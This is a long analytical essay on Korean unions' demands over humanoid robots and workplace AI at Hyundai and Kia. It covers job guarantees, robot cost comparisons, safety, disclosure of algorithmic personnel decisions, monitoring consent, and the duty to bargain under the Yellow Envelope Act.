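A promise not to dismiss anyone is the easiest employment guarantee for a company to keep. If 15 people keep retiring every year, the surplus of 25 disappears in another 20 months, and the company has 60 workers instead of 100 without dismissing anyone. Korean law also already makes redundancies difficult, since an employer must show an urgent business need and first try to avoid them. The promise therefore adds less protection for workers with secure jobs than its name suggests.

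The Hyundai chapter has accepted a similar bargain before. Woo and Kim report in *Survival Crisis Halts 'Solo Labor Row'* that in 2020 the chapter agreed to One-Kit, a production method that would need fewer workers, and prioritized natural attrition and reassignment over pay rises.

Keeping the headcount at 100 would cost 1.5 billion won a year for the 15 replacements, on top of the 2.5 billion for the 25 surplus workers, assuming the annual salary of 100 million won that the Hyundai chapter uses in its own calculations. The company would benefit from this spending only if it had other work for these 40 workers. If the promise covers the whole company, Hyundai could let this line shrink and hire at a new factory, but if it covers the line, Hyundai would have to pay 40 more people than the line needs.

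The union's Hyundai chapter has accepted new machinery in exchange for new jobs, without a headcount guarantee. In 2023 it agreed to "hypercasting", which forms a car body in one piece instead of welding many parts together, in a settlement that also included hiring 800 production workers, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Company Reaches Uncontested Labor-Management Agreement*. A fixed number of hires is easier to check than a headcount guarantee, but the workforce can still shrink if more than 800 people retire.

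Protection of pay and position matters most to the 25 workers who have to move. Without it, a skilled assembler could end up in a lower-paid job at another plant. But the protection covers only reassigned workers, so a company that dismissed all 25 would owe them nothing under it. Workers would therefore also need a ban on dismissals.

The agreement on rebuilding part of Hyundai's Ulsan complex gives workers from the affected lines priority for places at the new electric-vehicle factory and a right to return after the reconstruction, according to Herald Business' *Agreement reached Friday, two days after union secured strike rights on Wednesday*. But the two sides left compensation for the 40-month shutdown to later talks, and some union members called the deal a step back from what Kia's workers had.

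The three promises also don't protect the 60 people who stay on the line from a possible loss of pay. Hyundai has paid its production workers mainly by the hour for about 60 years, so if robots cut overtime, pay falls even if nobody loses a job. The demand for a monthly salary addresses this fear. On 8 July the two sides agreed to commission a study of such a system, according to 황예인 (2026) in *현대차 노사, '시급제→월급제' 임금체계 개편 검토*. Experts quoted by Lee (2026) in *Hyundai's AI-era wage reform faces productivity test* warned that any new system must protect income without lowering productivity.

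### What a robot costs against a worker

In its January statement, the Hyundai chapter said that three workers earning 100 million won each cost 300 million won a year, while a robot needs only maintenance after purchase. The published figures for Atlas are hard to compare with this calculation or with each other, because some are prices and others are production costs.

| Figure | Source | What it assumes |
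|---|---|---|
| 300 million won a year for workers | Hyundai chapter, in The Asia Business Daily | Three workers, salary only |
| About $130,000 (200 million won) for Atlas | The Asia Business Daily | Financial-sector estimate of the price, without upkeep |
| $130,000–140,000 | The Star | Possible opening price that Boston Dynamics gave analysts |
| $120,000, falling to $70,000 | Shin | Goldman Sachs price forecast; parts cost about $74,850 |
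| $140,000, falling to $30,000 | The Asia Business Daily | Production cost; the lower figure needs output above 50,000 robots |
| $5.10 an hour | The Star | Macquarie estimate at a price of $100,000, set against American car-plant wages of $20–38 |

In *로봇화(Robotization) 시대, 전환 리스크*, a report for the brokerage Kyobo Securities, 조 (2026) compares a robot costing about 200 million won with three shifts of workers costing about 300 million won a year and concludes that buying the robot makes economic sense. The comparison understates the robot's advantage because the robot is a single purchase, while the labor cost recurs every year. It also assumes three shifts, which overstates the savings at Hyundai, whose main Korean assembly lines have worked two since 2013. A robot there would replace two people at most.

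A fairer calculation spreads the robot's price over its working life. If a robot is priced at 200 million won, lasts five years, and needs upkeep of 10% of its price each year, it costs 60 million won a year, with 40 million for the purchase and 20 million for upkeep. Two workers cost 200 million won a year. On these assumptions, the robot is worth buying even if it does only 30% of the two workers' work. If it lasts only two years, it costs 120 million won a year and has to do 60%.

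The margin is narrower in Georgia, where Atlas will be used first. The Star reported that the opening price would allow a return on the investment within two years, which implies a saving of $65,000 to $70,000 a year. At $20 to $38 an hour, an American car worker earns about $42,000 to $79,000 for a full year of 2,080 hours. A robot could save just enough by replacing one worker near the top of that range, but it would have to replace nearly two near the bottom. To bring the cost down to $5.10 an hour, the buyer would have to spread $100,000 over some 19,600 hours of work, or about five years of two eight-hour shifts on working days, even if electricity and repairs were free.

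According to Notebookcheck, Hyundai could get the cost of a robot down to $130,000 only around 2030. It cites analysts who think even this is too expensive for replacing a skilled worker, because humanoids still lose their balance, overheat at the joints and handle objects imprecisely. At Korean wages, the price alone would not rule out the robot, but those faults could, by reducing how much work it gets done.

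A rival robot, the Figure 02, handled 90,000 parts and ran for 1,250 hours in 11 months at BMW's plant in South Carolina, according to Chea (2026) in the Korea JoongAng Daily's *Optimus joins Tesla's line, but Atlas can't even cross Hyundai's plant*. The schedule she reports, ten hours every weekday, would have come to nearly 2,400 hours over that period, so the robot either stood idle for about half of the time or reached the full schedule late. This is limited evidence from a trial of an early model, but the robot ran for far fewer hours than the 24 a day that Park Sang-man fears.

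### A legal right to say no

The KMWU wants more than promises from individual companies. Park seeks a legal right to "veto or give consent over key AI deployments," as The Korea Times put it. This right could take two forms, which differ when the union does not respond. If the law required consent, the employer would have to wait for the union to say yes, but if the union had only a veto, the employer could go ahead unless the union said no, probably within a deadline.

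Unlike a clause at Hyundai or Kia, a legal right could also cover workplaces where the union is too weak to win its own clause, and it would not depend on the next round of bargaining. But Park has not explained which deployments count as "key", or what happens if the two sides never agree. A rule that sent deadlocks to an arbitrator would give the union a strong bargaining position. Without such a rule, a union could block a machine permanently.

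조 argues that the Hyundai chapter already has a de facto veto because its collective agreement requires an employment stability committee when the company brings in new machinery. That requirement gives the union a veto only if the committee must agree before the machines arrive, and 조 does not show that it must. She also describes the chapter as using its veto against Atlas, but Hyundai has not scheduled Atlas for any Korean plant, so the chapter has not yet had a deployment to refuse.

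### Testing the argument for consent

The unions argue, roughly, that robots will become cheaper than workers and that companies will then use them for work that union members do. They say members will lose jobs or income as a result, and that only a right to refuse can prevent this.

The claim about cost is plausible for Korea, though it assumes that a robot lasts for years and works at a reasonable pace. The claim that robots will take members' work is also plausible. Hyundai's vice chairman, Jang Jaehoon, said at CES that the group would use robots for dangerous and repetitive tasks that people do not want, and that robots would create new kinds of work. Park also wants robots to do dangerous work first, such as firefighting and underwater work in shipyards. But Atlas will start with sequencing, which is repetitive and employs many people.

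It is less certain that members would lose their jobs. With 15 retirements a year, the line in the example could absorb the posts lost to 40 robots in under three years without dismissing anyone, and One-Kit shows that the Hyundai chapter will accept attrition. Lost overtime is a more immediate danger to people already on the payroll. The people most exposed to dismissal are outside the chapter, including the subcontractors' workers who sort parts today. A guarantee that counts only Hyundai's own employees would leave them out.

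The weakest step in the argument is the claim that only a right to refuse robots is enough. If a company guaranteed headcount and pay, it would be bound by that guarantee whichever machines it bought, and the union would not need to assess them. But a company that runs short of money can fail to honor the guarantee, and by then the robots are already on the production line. Requiring union consent lets the union act earlier. In practice, consent would probably be useful mainly in bargaining, much as the chapter accepted hypercasting in a package that included 800 jobs.

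That trade could delay the company. Chea contrasts Hyundai with Tesla, which has no company-wide union and is already trying its Optimus robot in logistics work at its Texas factory. She adds that even Europe's strong unions have not blocked humanoids, but her main example, BMW's South Carolina plant, is in the United States. Mercedes-Benz's trial in Hungary is better evidence, though a request to test a few robots is much smaller than one to replace thousands of jobs. Susanne Bieller of the International Federation of Robotics, which represents the robot industry, told the newspaper that Korean companies should win their unions' support because productivity depends partly on staff accepting the technology. Her argument supports seeking union consent, but it doesn't show that consent should be compulsory.

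A Korean agreement has little direct power over robots in Georgia. It binds Hyundai Motor and the union and covers the company's employees in Korea, whereas the Metaplant belongs to a separate American company with its own workforce. Hyundai could honour "not a single robot" at every Korean plant and still use any number of robots at the Metaplant. The clause could even lead it to move production there. The Hyundai chapter also objects to moving work to the Metaplant, according to The Free Press Journal's *Hyundai Motor Labour Union Vows To Block Humanoid Robots Without Prior Approval*. Hyundai wants the plant to be able to build 500,000 cars a year by 2028.

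The demands at Kia come closer to a solution because they concern decisions made in Korea. The parent company could agree by contract not to approve an investment abroad without the union's consent, or to keep making certain parts at home. The union would still have no say over how an American factory organises its work, but it could influence whether the parent pays for the factory. The company would have a strong reason to refuse such a clause, because it would heavily restrict decisions that boards normally make alone.

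A guarantee for current staff also does little for people who have not yet been hired. Chea reports that the Hyundai chapter complained that robots would give the company an excuse not to hire. This problem matters a good deal to young Koreans looking for work. Maintaining headcount addresses it, unlike a ban on dismissals, because every retirement then creates a vacancy.

The union's demand for later retirement works against its demand for job security. Korea Economic Daily's *Hyundai Motor Group Unions Launch First-Ever Joint Strike Push Involving 87,000 Workers* reports that Kia's chapter wrote to unions at 38 branches and chapters of the Hyundai group in May, and that the joint demands included job security in the AI transition and a retirement age of 65. Hyundai's workers now retire at 60. If nobody on the line of 100 retired that year, 40 people would be surplus instead of 25, and even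 a headcount guarantee would create no vacancies. *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협* (권 and 황, 2026) reports that Hyundai promised 500 production jobs over two years in August. For someone hoping to join the company, that promise is worth more than a ban on dismissals.

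## Safety, personal data and decisions made by software

Workers who keep their jobs after robots arrive may have to work alongside them, and their promotions may depend on a score produced by software. Hyundai answered in June that existing law already protects workers. That claim is more plausible here than it was for job losses, because the Personal Information Protection Act and the AI Basic Act both apply to at least some of the software that employers use on their staff.

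### Dangerous work first

In The Korea Times, Park Sang-man proposed that robots start with dangerous work, such as underwater jobs in shipyards, rather than with tasks that employ large numbers of people. This would protect both workers' safety and their jobs, but the two aims conflict when a dangerous task employs many people. Heavy lifting, for example, causes many back injuries but also employs many workers, and Park has not said whether robots should take it over.

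Safety is the least developed of the union's AI demands. The model clauses that Park described in April include no safety rule, and the July strike demands that IndustriALL listed mention "employment and human rights protections" but not accidents.

Mobile robots need different safeguards from conventional industrial robots, which stay in one place and can be fenced off. Korean safety standards ordinarily require a fence at least 1.8 metres high around a working robot, although the labour minister can exempt models that meet recognised safety standards. A cart that crosses the factory floor can't be fenced in, so the people around it depend on it to detect them and stop, and a faulty sensor can lead to an injury. Stopping a two-legged humanoid can also be dangerous, because it may fall on someone nearby if it loses power.

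In November 2023 a robot arm crushed a robotics company employee to death at a vegetable-packing plant in South Gyeongsang province. He was inspecting its sensors, and the arm had apparently registered him as a box of produce. The arm was fixed in place, so the accident is weak evidence about carts. But even a highly automated site needs people to inspect machines, as he was doing, and to clear jams, and they have to get closer to the machines than anyone else.

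The Occupational Safety and Health Act defines an industrial accident as a death, injury or disease caused by, among other things, equipment or the work itself. This clearly covers an injury from a collision with a robot, and might cover an illness brought on by keeping up with one. The OECD's *Seizing the opportunities and managing the risks*, a chapter of its study of AI and the Korean labour market, warns that general safety laws may have gaps in covering AI and that labour inspectors may not know enough to deal with it.

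The AI Basic Act adds little here. It sets special rules for "high-impact" AI in listed areas, which include nuclear facilities, drinking water and transport systems but not factory machinery, though the government can add areas by decree (CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, 2025). 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reports criticism that Korea lacks adequate procedures for assigning blame and compensating victims when an AI system acts on its own and causes an accident.

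A chapter could fill some of these gaps itself. According to the lawyer Kim Sang-yu, unions can bargain over safety measures connected with a change in working methods under the labour ministry's September guideline. A useful clause might set a speed limit for carts, require an emergency stop within everyone's reach, and bar people from the area where a walking robot could fall.

### Disclosure of data and algorithms

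The union also wants companies to disclose the data and algorithms behind personnel decisions that involve AI. "Algorithm" could mean anything from a one-line description to the source code, so a chapter would have to specify how much detail it wants.

| What the company discloses | What a worker learns | Example for a promotion score |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Software took part in the decision | A program ranked the candidates |
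| Data | Which records it used | Attendance, output, supervisors' ratings |
| Criteria | What raises or lowers the score, and roughly how much | Absence counts for more than output |
| Code and weights | The exact calculation | The formula itself |

To challenge a decision made by software, a worker mostly needs to know the criteria it used. If absences count heavily against workers, someone who took parental leave or was recovering from an injury can see why they ranked low, and the union can argue that such absences should not count. Seeing the code would help few members, and with a modern machine-learning system, even experts often cannot tell from the weights why the system produced a result.

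Korean law already requires companies to explain the criteria for automated decisions in some cases. Article 4 of the *Personal Information Protection Act* (2023, KLRI's official English translation) gives people the right to refuse a fully automated decision or request an explanation of it. The detailed rules took effect on 15 March 2024. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, the explanation must include the result, the main types of personal data used, and the main criteria, including how each type of data affected the decision. The company may decline for a legitimate reason, such as a risk of unfair harm to another person's life, property or other interests. The Act also requires companies to publish the criteria and procedures for their automated decisions.

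The individual explanation comes after the decision and goes to the person who asked for it. The union wants disclosure to cover every personnel decision that uses AI, including those where a manager makes the final decision. The union would also receive the information, so it could compare workers' cases and notice patterns that no worker could see alone.

### Human judgement or a signature

Another model clause would bar companies from using AI to "fully replace human judgment". A company could satisfy the literal wording by having a manager glance at a ranking and sign it. To have any effect, the clause needs a test of what the manager does. A reasonable test would be whether the manager has the worker's file as well as the score, has time to read it, is free to decide differently, and can give reasons other than the score.

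The lawyer Lee Geun-woo takes a similar view of the AI Basic Act in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026). He writes that if the person in charge simply copies the AI's ranking, their name on the approval line will hardly prove that a human made the decision. A screen with only an approve button may even leave a record that the human's role was a formality.

Under the Personal Information Protection Act, however, a manager's signature can leave the worker worse off. According to Chambers' *Concretizing Rights of Data Subjects in the AI Era*, a decision counts as automated only if the company makes it with a fully automated system "without human intervention". If a manager signs the decision, the employer can therefore argue that it was not automated and that the worker is owed no explanation. The regulator might answer that signing without a real review is not intervention, but the worker would first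 have to show that there was no real review, without the explanation that could reveal this.

The right to refuse a decision is weaker still. Article 37-2, reproduced in Prighter's *Rights of Data Subjects for Automated Decision*, applies only where the decision significantly affects a person's rights or duties, and it exempts decisions based on consent, a legal requirement or a contract. Shin & Kim's *「개인정보 보호법 시행령」 개정안 국무회의 의결* (2024) explains that a clear warning in a consent form or contract is enough to remove the right to refuse, leaving only the rights to explanation and review. Since employers write the employment contracts, they can remove the right to refuse for most of their staff by including such a warning.

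Older labour law gives better protection against the most serious decisions. Yang Seung-yeop of the Korea Labor Institute argues in *인공지능의 노동법 이슈와 정책 과제* that software can select people by numerical criteria, but that transfers, discipline and dismissals must also be justified. The Supreme Court judges that justification by abstract standards of fairness, so he thinks a person must make the final decision. His argument is strongest for dismissal and much weaker for promotion, where employers ordinarily have wide discretion.

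### Who has duties under the AI Basic Act

The AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. Its high-impact areas include judgements that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations, "such as employment and loan assessments" in CSET's translation. The Korean word translated as "employment" is *chaeyong*, which means hiring, so the text does not clearly cover people who already have a job. Lee Geun-woo thinks that "such as" leaves room for appraisals and promotions. A 2026 bill from the lawmaker Jeon Jong-deok and ten colleagues would add AI that significantly influences job placement, the allocation of tasks or personnel management to the high-impact areas, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026).

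A system is high-impact only if it is used in a listed area and has a serious effect on people. Under the science ministry's guideline, how serious the effect is depends partly on how much a human really intervenes. A program that ranks job applicants could well meet this requirement, but one that corrects spelling in their applications would not. Bae, Kim & Lee's *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025) lists the resulting duties, including managing risks, protecting users, making results explainable, providing for human intervention where necessary and keeping records.

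These duties fall on "AI business operators", meaning companies that develop AI or use it to provide products and services to others. Lee Geun-woo explains in *우리 회사는 AI를 '쓰는' 쪽 or '제공하는' 쪽* (2026) that a company which buys a hiring tool and uses it only in-house normally counts as a user, without an operator's duties. The job applicant is an "affected person", which the Act defines separately. An employer could become a developer by controlling the design of a system it commissions, or by retraining a general model for a purpose its maker did not intend. But if a carmaker buys an ordinary appraisal program, most of the Act's duties would fall on the seller.

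Jang Yeo-kyung, a director of the Institute for Digital Rights, considers this exemption the Act's biggest flaw. In an interview, *'영향받는 자'의 권리* (2026), she argues that the people on whom an organisation uses AI should have rights, including a right to an explanation. Business groups want looser regulation. Busan Ilbo's *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (2026) reports that the Federation of Korean Industries proposed 19 changes in October, amid complaints that AI used only inside a company faces the same regulation as services for customers. That complaint is hard to reconcile with Lee's account, so companies seem unsure how far the Act reaches.

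Enforcement is weak for now. The duties already apply, but the government has promised a grace period of at least a year on investigations and fines. 최 (2026) reports in *고영향 AI 담당 8명 전원 겸직⋯NIA "증원 검토"* that all eight people who handle high-impact AI at the responsible state agency also have other work. Hyundai's answer in June was therefore too confident about this law in particular.

### Monitoring and consent

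Park's last model clause would stop companies from using AI to "secretly monitor workers without their consent". The word "secretly" weakens the clause, because an employer could post a notice and argue that the monitoring is no longer secret. Office staff at GM Korea already know that managers check how much they use Glean, so a ban on secret monitoring might not help them. A stronger clause would require consent for open monitoring too.

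Under the Personal Information Protection Act, people may decide whether to consent to the use of their data, and to how much. The company must state its purpose, collect only the minimum data that purpose requires, and not use the data for anything else. For consent to be valid, a worker therefore needs to know what the company will record and why, and to be able to refuse without suffering for it, which is difficult when the company decides their pay. For this reason the OECD doubts that individual consent means much at work. It adds that in Korean workplaces the union's agreement counts as consent, or, where there is no union, the agreement of more than half of the workers. This closely resembles a separate rule about unfavourable changes to a company's rules of employment. It is also hard to reconcile with Article 4 of the Act, which gives the right to each person, so an employer who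 relied on the union's agreement alone would be taking a risk.

The law on consultation is clearer, at least for cameras. Labour-management councils must discuss equipment for monitoring workers, and on 29 June 2023 the Supreme Court ruled on a case in which a company had skipped this step. Union members had covered its security cameras with black plastic bags, and prosecutors charged them with interfering with the business. Ius Laboris' *Korean employees justified in covering security cameras* (2023) explains that the court upheld the convictions over cameras that did not film workers, such as those on the perimeter fence. But the court held that the members were justified in covering cameras that regularly filmed people at work or at the entrance. The employees had not consented, and the company had no record of looking for other ways to protect its property and prevent fires.

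According to The Asia Business Daily's *Covering CCTV Installed Without Worker Consent Is Not Work Interference*, 16 cameras on major facilities and three at entrances had filmed many workers. The court held that a camera that in effect monitors workers is surveillance equipment, even if the company installed it for another reason. The case concerned only cameras, but the same reasoning would apply to software that logs every scan or keystroke.

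Many employers do not seem to consult. In a survey by the labour group Workplace Gapjil 119, reported in The Asia Business Daily's *1 in 5 Workers Experience or Witness CCTV Surveillance*, 65.7% of respondents had cameras at work. Only 30.9% said the company had consulted employees before installing them, while 34.6% said it had not and the same share did not know. The labour ministry's manual treats excessive camera monitoring as a form of workplace bullying. But the group complains in The Asia Business Daily's *CCTV Surveillance and Messenger Monitoring* that labour law hardly regulates electronic surveillance, so disputes depend on general laws about personal data, communications and location. Consultation also leaves the final decision with the employer, whereas the union's clause would require consent.

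### A safety camera that also records pace

Suppose a company installs a camera where robot carts cross a walkway. When someone steps in front of a cart, the system stops it. The recordings also show how long each worker takes to collect a part, and after a few months a manager wants to use these times in appraisals.

If the company gave accident prevention as the purpose, using the times in appraisals would go beyond that purpose and break the basic principles of the Personal Information Protection Act. Blurring faces alone would not solve the problem. If only one person works at each station, a time and a station number identify them, and the Act's definition of personal information includes data that a company can easily combine with other data to identify someone. The Act would still apply if the camera were mounted on the cart, because it has a separate category for cameras on movable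 objects.

The company would also have to consult the council, since the camera regularly films people at work. It would have a better case on consent than the employer in 2023 did, because preventing an injury matters more than protecting property. But it would still help to record what else it tried, such as barriers or sensors that detect a person without taking a picture.

The union's clause works well for the appraisals but badly for the emergency stop, which has to protect even the one worker in fifty who refuses to be filmed. A sensible agreement would let the system stop carts for everyone and require all footage except near misses to be deleted quickly. It would also forbid using the footage in appraisals unless the workers agreed to that separately.

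### A score that ranks staff for promotion

Suppose 200 employees are candidates for 20 promotions. A program the company has bought ranks them by output, attendance and supervisors' ratings. A committee of managers meets for 90 minutes and approves the top 20 unchanged. If the managers considered every candidate, they spent an average of 27 seconds on each.

The company would argue that the committee made the decision, so the candidates have no right to the explanation required for automated decisions. A candidate could reply that 27 seconds does not amount to human intervention, but would need to know what happened in the meeting. The program may well count as high-impact under the AI Basic Act, since its ranking in effect settled the result. If so, the seller must be able to explain the main criteria, but the employer, as a user, probably has no such duty to the candidates.

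The union's clauses would improve workers' position considerably. The company would have to disclose the three kinds of data and how it used them, and the committee would need to exercise some independent judgement. Managers could, for example, write a short assessment of each serious candidate before they see the scores. The company could then record how often the final list differs from the program's. If the two lists never differed in five years, that would be suspicious but not conclusive, because a careful committee and a good program might agree.

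### Trade secrets and safety

Employers can fairly object to disclosing everything about a scoring program, because the seller may regard the formula as its most valuable asset and the employer may have promised to keep it secret. The objection to disclosing the criteria is much weaker, since Korean law already requires companies to explain the main criteria behind a fully automated decision. If a dispute depends on the formula, an independent expert could examine it in confidence.

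Sometimes the employer will not have the information. Lee Geun-woo points out that even a company with its own duties under the AI Basic Act can only request documents from the developer, and the developer only has to "endeavour" to cooperate. He advises companies to secure the documents by contract. A chapter could also ask the company not to buy a personnel tool whose seller refuses to explain its criteria.

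Employers might also worry that staff who know the criteria will work towards the score. Promotion criteria are meant to have that effect, and it is a problem only if they measure the wrong thing. If workers can raise their score by rushing jobs, the scoring program is flawed whether or not they know how it works.

ITIF, an American technology think tank critical of the unions, agrees in *KCTU's Digital Policy Push Risks Protecting Yesterday's Jobs* (2026) that Korea needs safeguards for AI-based evaluation and workplace surveillance, but it distinguishes transparency from rules that in effect make employers ask permission. That distinction would allow a disclosure requirement but not a consent requirement. The employers' case against requiring consent is strong on safety, because a company that has to wait for every worker's consent before it switches on a collision sensor could leave people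 in danger.

A company that records pace to prevent accidents, on the grounds that tired or hurried workers make more mistakes, usually needs figures for a shift or a section of the line, not for a named person. It would also get better information if workers trusted it not to punish them, because people who expect a recording to be used against them have a reason to hide near misses or cover the camera.

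## Whether employers must bargain over AI

A company may accept any of the KMWU's demands, but whether it must discuss them depends on whether AI is a compulsory subject of bargaining. In Korea, refusing to bargain over a compulsory subject without good reason is an unfair labour practice, punishable by up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 20 million won. The union may also strike over a compulsory subject after mediation and a vote. The company can refuse to discuss other subjects, and a strike over them is probably illegal.

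### Two changes to Article 2

The National Assembly passed the Yellow Envelope Act on 24 August 2025, and it took effect on 10 March 2026. Its nickname comes from a 2014 campaign in which people sent donations in yellow envelopes to Ssangyong Motor workers who owed damages over a strike. The Act limits such damages claims and lets unions take industrial action when an employer breaks a collective agreement, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). The important changes for AI are to two definitions in Article 2 of the trade union law.

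Legislators widened the definition of an employer, which had covered the business owner, its managers and anyone acting for the owner in staff matters. Under the sentence they added, reproduced in the Supreme Court of Korea's *2018다296229 단체교섭청구의 소* (2026), a company with no employment contract with a worker counts as that worker's employer if it can "substantially and specifically control or determine" the worker's conditions, but only "within that scope". A carmaker that controls safety on its factory floor but not a subcontractor's wages would therefore be a principal employer, and would have to bargain with the subcontractor's workers over safety but not wages.

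The amendment also changed the definition of a labour dispute. In KLRI's English translation of the old text, a dispute had to concern matters such as "wages, working hours, welfare, dismissal, and other treatments". The amendment added disagreements over "management decisions that affect working conditions". The clause does not require the effect to be large, certain or bad for workers. The Korea Times' *'Yellow envelope law' meets age of robot workers* (January 2026) described the new law as covering decisions that "significantly" affect working conditions, but that word is not in the clause. Labour experts told the newspaper that the clause clearly covers large-scale automation.

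The amendment widened the definition of a dispute but did not expressly oblige employers to bargain over such decisions. Since then, the argument has largely been about how much of a duty to bargain the wider definition creates.

### Management rights before the Act

Korean courts used to give employers strong protection from having to bargain over business decisions. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that whether to carry out redundancies or merge departments is a high-level business decision and, in principle, not a subject for collective bargaining. A strike to stop a restructuring was unlawful even if the restructuring was bound to change working conditions, unless the company had acted without good reason or in bad faith. A year later the court tied this freedom, which employers call their management rights, to the constitution's protection of property, occupation and economic activity.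 Under this doctrine, a strike to keep the Atlas robot out of Hyundai's Korean plants would almost certainly have been illegal, regardless of how many jobs were at risk.

Unions could still bargain over some of the consequences of a restructuring. In the Supreme Court's 2026 shipyard case, decided under the old law, the union had asked to negotiate over "employment security". Four dissenting judges could not tell whether it wanted to contest a restructuring or to discuss how to avoid dismissals if one went ahead. They thought the lower court should have found out, because the restructuring itself was not open to bargaining.

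Jisoon Park, a law professor at Korea University, objects that the new clause sets constitutionally protected management rights against workers' rights to organise, bargain and take collective action. He told The Asia Business Daily that companies still do not have to bargain over a merger or sale itself, but must bargain over any layoffs or transfers that accompany it. He thinks this inevitably adds to the burden on companies.

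The dissenting judges' reasoning suggests a reply, because they pointed out that Article 33 of the constitution expressly guarantees labour rights, that these rights have force even without a statute, and that bargaining is the most central of them. They were discussing who counts as an employer, not whether management decisions are open to bargaining. But if both sides have constitutional rights, a law is not unconstitutional merely because those rights conflict, and legislators have to decide where the limits lie. The duty to bargain also requires only good-faith negotiation, so Hyundai could listen to the chapter's objections to Atlas, reject them and buy the robots anyway. The union could then strike, and Jisoon Park's objection is stronger at that point, since a long strike might keep the robots out as effectively as a veto.

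### The union's argument in four steps

The case for compulsory bargaining over AI runs roughly as follows.

1. Bringing AI into a workplace is a management decision.
2. That decision affects working conditions.
3. Employers must bargain over management decisions that affect working conditions.
4. Employers must therefore bargain over bringing in AI.

Employers can hardly deny that introducing AI is a management decision, because their claim to management rights depends on its being one. In some marginal cases, the employer may not have decided anything, such as when an outside supplier replaces the model behind an office tool overnight.

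Whether a decision to adopt AI affects working conditions depends on the system and on how long after the decision one looks. Some business decisions clearly change working conditions. Lotte Chemical and HD Hyundai Chemical, for example, plan to close a plant at Daesan that can make 1.1 million tonnes of ethylene a year, and its operators cannot stay in their posts once it closes. With AI, the same purchase can have very different results. A company that buys 20 robots might move 40 people to other lines, cut overtime, or run the robots alongside existing staff for a year and then return the machines. When the company places the order, perhaps nobody there knows which will happen.

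The rule that employers must bargain over such decisions is the most contested step. If a lawful subject of dispute is also a subject of bargaining, the rule follows fairly naturally from the wording of the Act, but the labour ministry reads the Act more narrowly.

### The ministry's guidelines

Under the interpretive guidelines the ministry published in February 2026, a company had to bargain if a management decision led to mass layoffs or transfers. On 3 September the ministry added implementing guidelines, mainly to deal with other disputes. Unions at Samsung Electronics and elsewhere had been demanding a fixed percentage of profits as bonuses, and there was a dispute over whether a union could bargain about new chip plants in the southwest. In *Korea limits scope for strikes over bonuses, AI and factory moves*, Lim (2026) described the bonus formula as the central issue. AI takes up one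 row of the guidelines' table of examples, which the law firm Shin & Kim reproduces.

| Management decision | No duty to bargain over | Duty to bargain, once staffing plans are known to exist, over |
|---|---|---|
| Building or moving a factory | The decision itself | Transfers to the new site, shift patterns, help with moving and commuting |
| Selling or buying a business | The decision itself | Keeping staff on, avoiding dismissals, preserving existing conditions |
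| Adopting AI or other new technology | The decision itself | Transfers caused by restructuring, job security, working hours, safety measures for new working methods |

Under the ministry's test, a company need not bargain while a decision creates only a "possibility" that working conditions will change, even if it has formally announced the decision. The duty to bargain arises when detailed plans, for example on staffing, make a change "objectively expected". The company must then bargain over the change, but still not over the decision behind it.

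*Can't Strike Because of 'N% Performance Bonuses'* (Cho, 2026) lists the evidence that the ministry would accept. This includes a company's announcement of layoffs, a transfer plan published with the plan for a new factory, internal papers circulated for approval, and documents that management has given to the labour-management council. An executive's vague remark or the union's own guess does not count.

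This list gives companies a reason to delay planning for staffing changes. Careful planning and early briefings to the company's council produce the papers that trigger the duty to bargain, so an employer can delay bargaining by buying the robots first and working out the staffing later. A joint impact assessment like the one the KMWU wants would make that harder.

*New labor rules cloud Korea's chip project, draw fire from both sides* (Jung, 2026) reported that both sides attacked the guidelines. The Korea Enterprises Federation, the main employers' lobby, wanted transfers caused by new technology excluded as well. According to Financial News' *Reassignments resulting from new plant construction should be excluded* (2026), it argued that disputes over transfers would restrict companies' authority over personnel and could disrupt large investments. That is a fair prediction, because almost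 any big automation project transfers some workers. But it is a weak legal argument, because where people work and what job they do are clearly working conditions.

Unions called the guidelines an illegal narrowing of the Act, and the text largely supports them. Even the old definition of a dispute covered dismissals and "other treatments", so a union could already bargain over much of what the ministry puts in the right-hand column. If unions still cannot bargain over the decision itself, the new words about management decisions seem to add little. The ministry's best defence is that the new words allow bargaining earlier, once a transfer plan exists but before anyone has moved. The ministry also says it must balance labour rights against the freedom to do business.

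The guidelines do not settle the matter. Money Today's *Do not patch with guidelines; amend the Yellow Envelope Act instead* (2026), an editorial critical of the Act, points out that they are neither a law nor a decree. It also predicts arguments over when a change becomes objectively expected, with management calling an early plan its own business and the union calling the same plan restructuring. According to Cho, the ministry holds that a company commits no unfair labour practice by refusing to discuss a non-compulsory subject, and that if a union strikes anyway, the strike's legitimacy will depend on Supreme Court precedent. But the leading precedents on management decisions were decided under the old law, and the two sides dispute whether they survive the amendment.

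Shin & Kim, which advises companies, therefore warns them not to turn down a request merely because it conflicts with the guidelines. It also expects unions to word their demands to get around the guidelines. Kia's chapter could easily do so. Its demand for guaranteed employment whenever new technology arrives looks like a demand about technology, but it could instead ask for a general limit on dismissals, which is an ordinary subject of bargaining.

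### A robot at Ulsan, a robot in Georgia and an office assistant

If Hyundai decided to bring Atlas to a line at its Ulsan complex, its duty to bargain under the guidelines would develop roughly as follows.

| What has happened | Must Hyundai bargain? |
|---|---|
| An executive says robots will come to Korea one day | No |
| The company orders 20 robots for Ulsan | No, because this is the decision to adopt the technology |
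| Managers circulate a plan to move 40 workers off the line | Yes, over transfers, job security, hours and safety |
| The robots arrive and the company plans to end overtime | Yes, over working hours and the pay that depends on them |
| The union demands that the robots leave | No |

The chapter's January position, that not one robot may come in without its agreement, fails this test because it concerns the decision to bring in robots. The chapter would get its legal right to negotiate only after Hyundai had ordered the machines, when cancelling them would be expensive. Starting that late would weaken the chapter's position, but it would still have leverage, because a lawful strike over the transfer of 40 workers would stop the same line as an unlawful strike over the robots. Shin & Kim complains on companies' behalf that restructuring follows such decisions so often that the guidelines may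 only postpone the strike.

Hyundai might also have obligations to the chapter beyond what the law requires. A ministry official, discussing bonuses, told Cho that existing collective agreements remain valid and that the two sides may voluntarily negotiate over non-compulsory subjects. If Hyundai's agreement already commits it to take new machinery to a joint committee, that commitment still applies under the guidelines.

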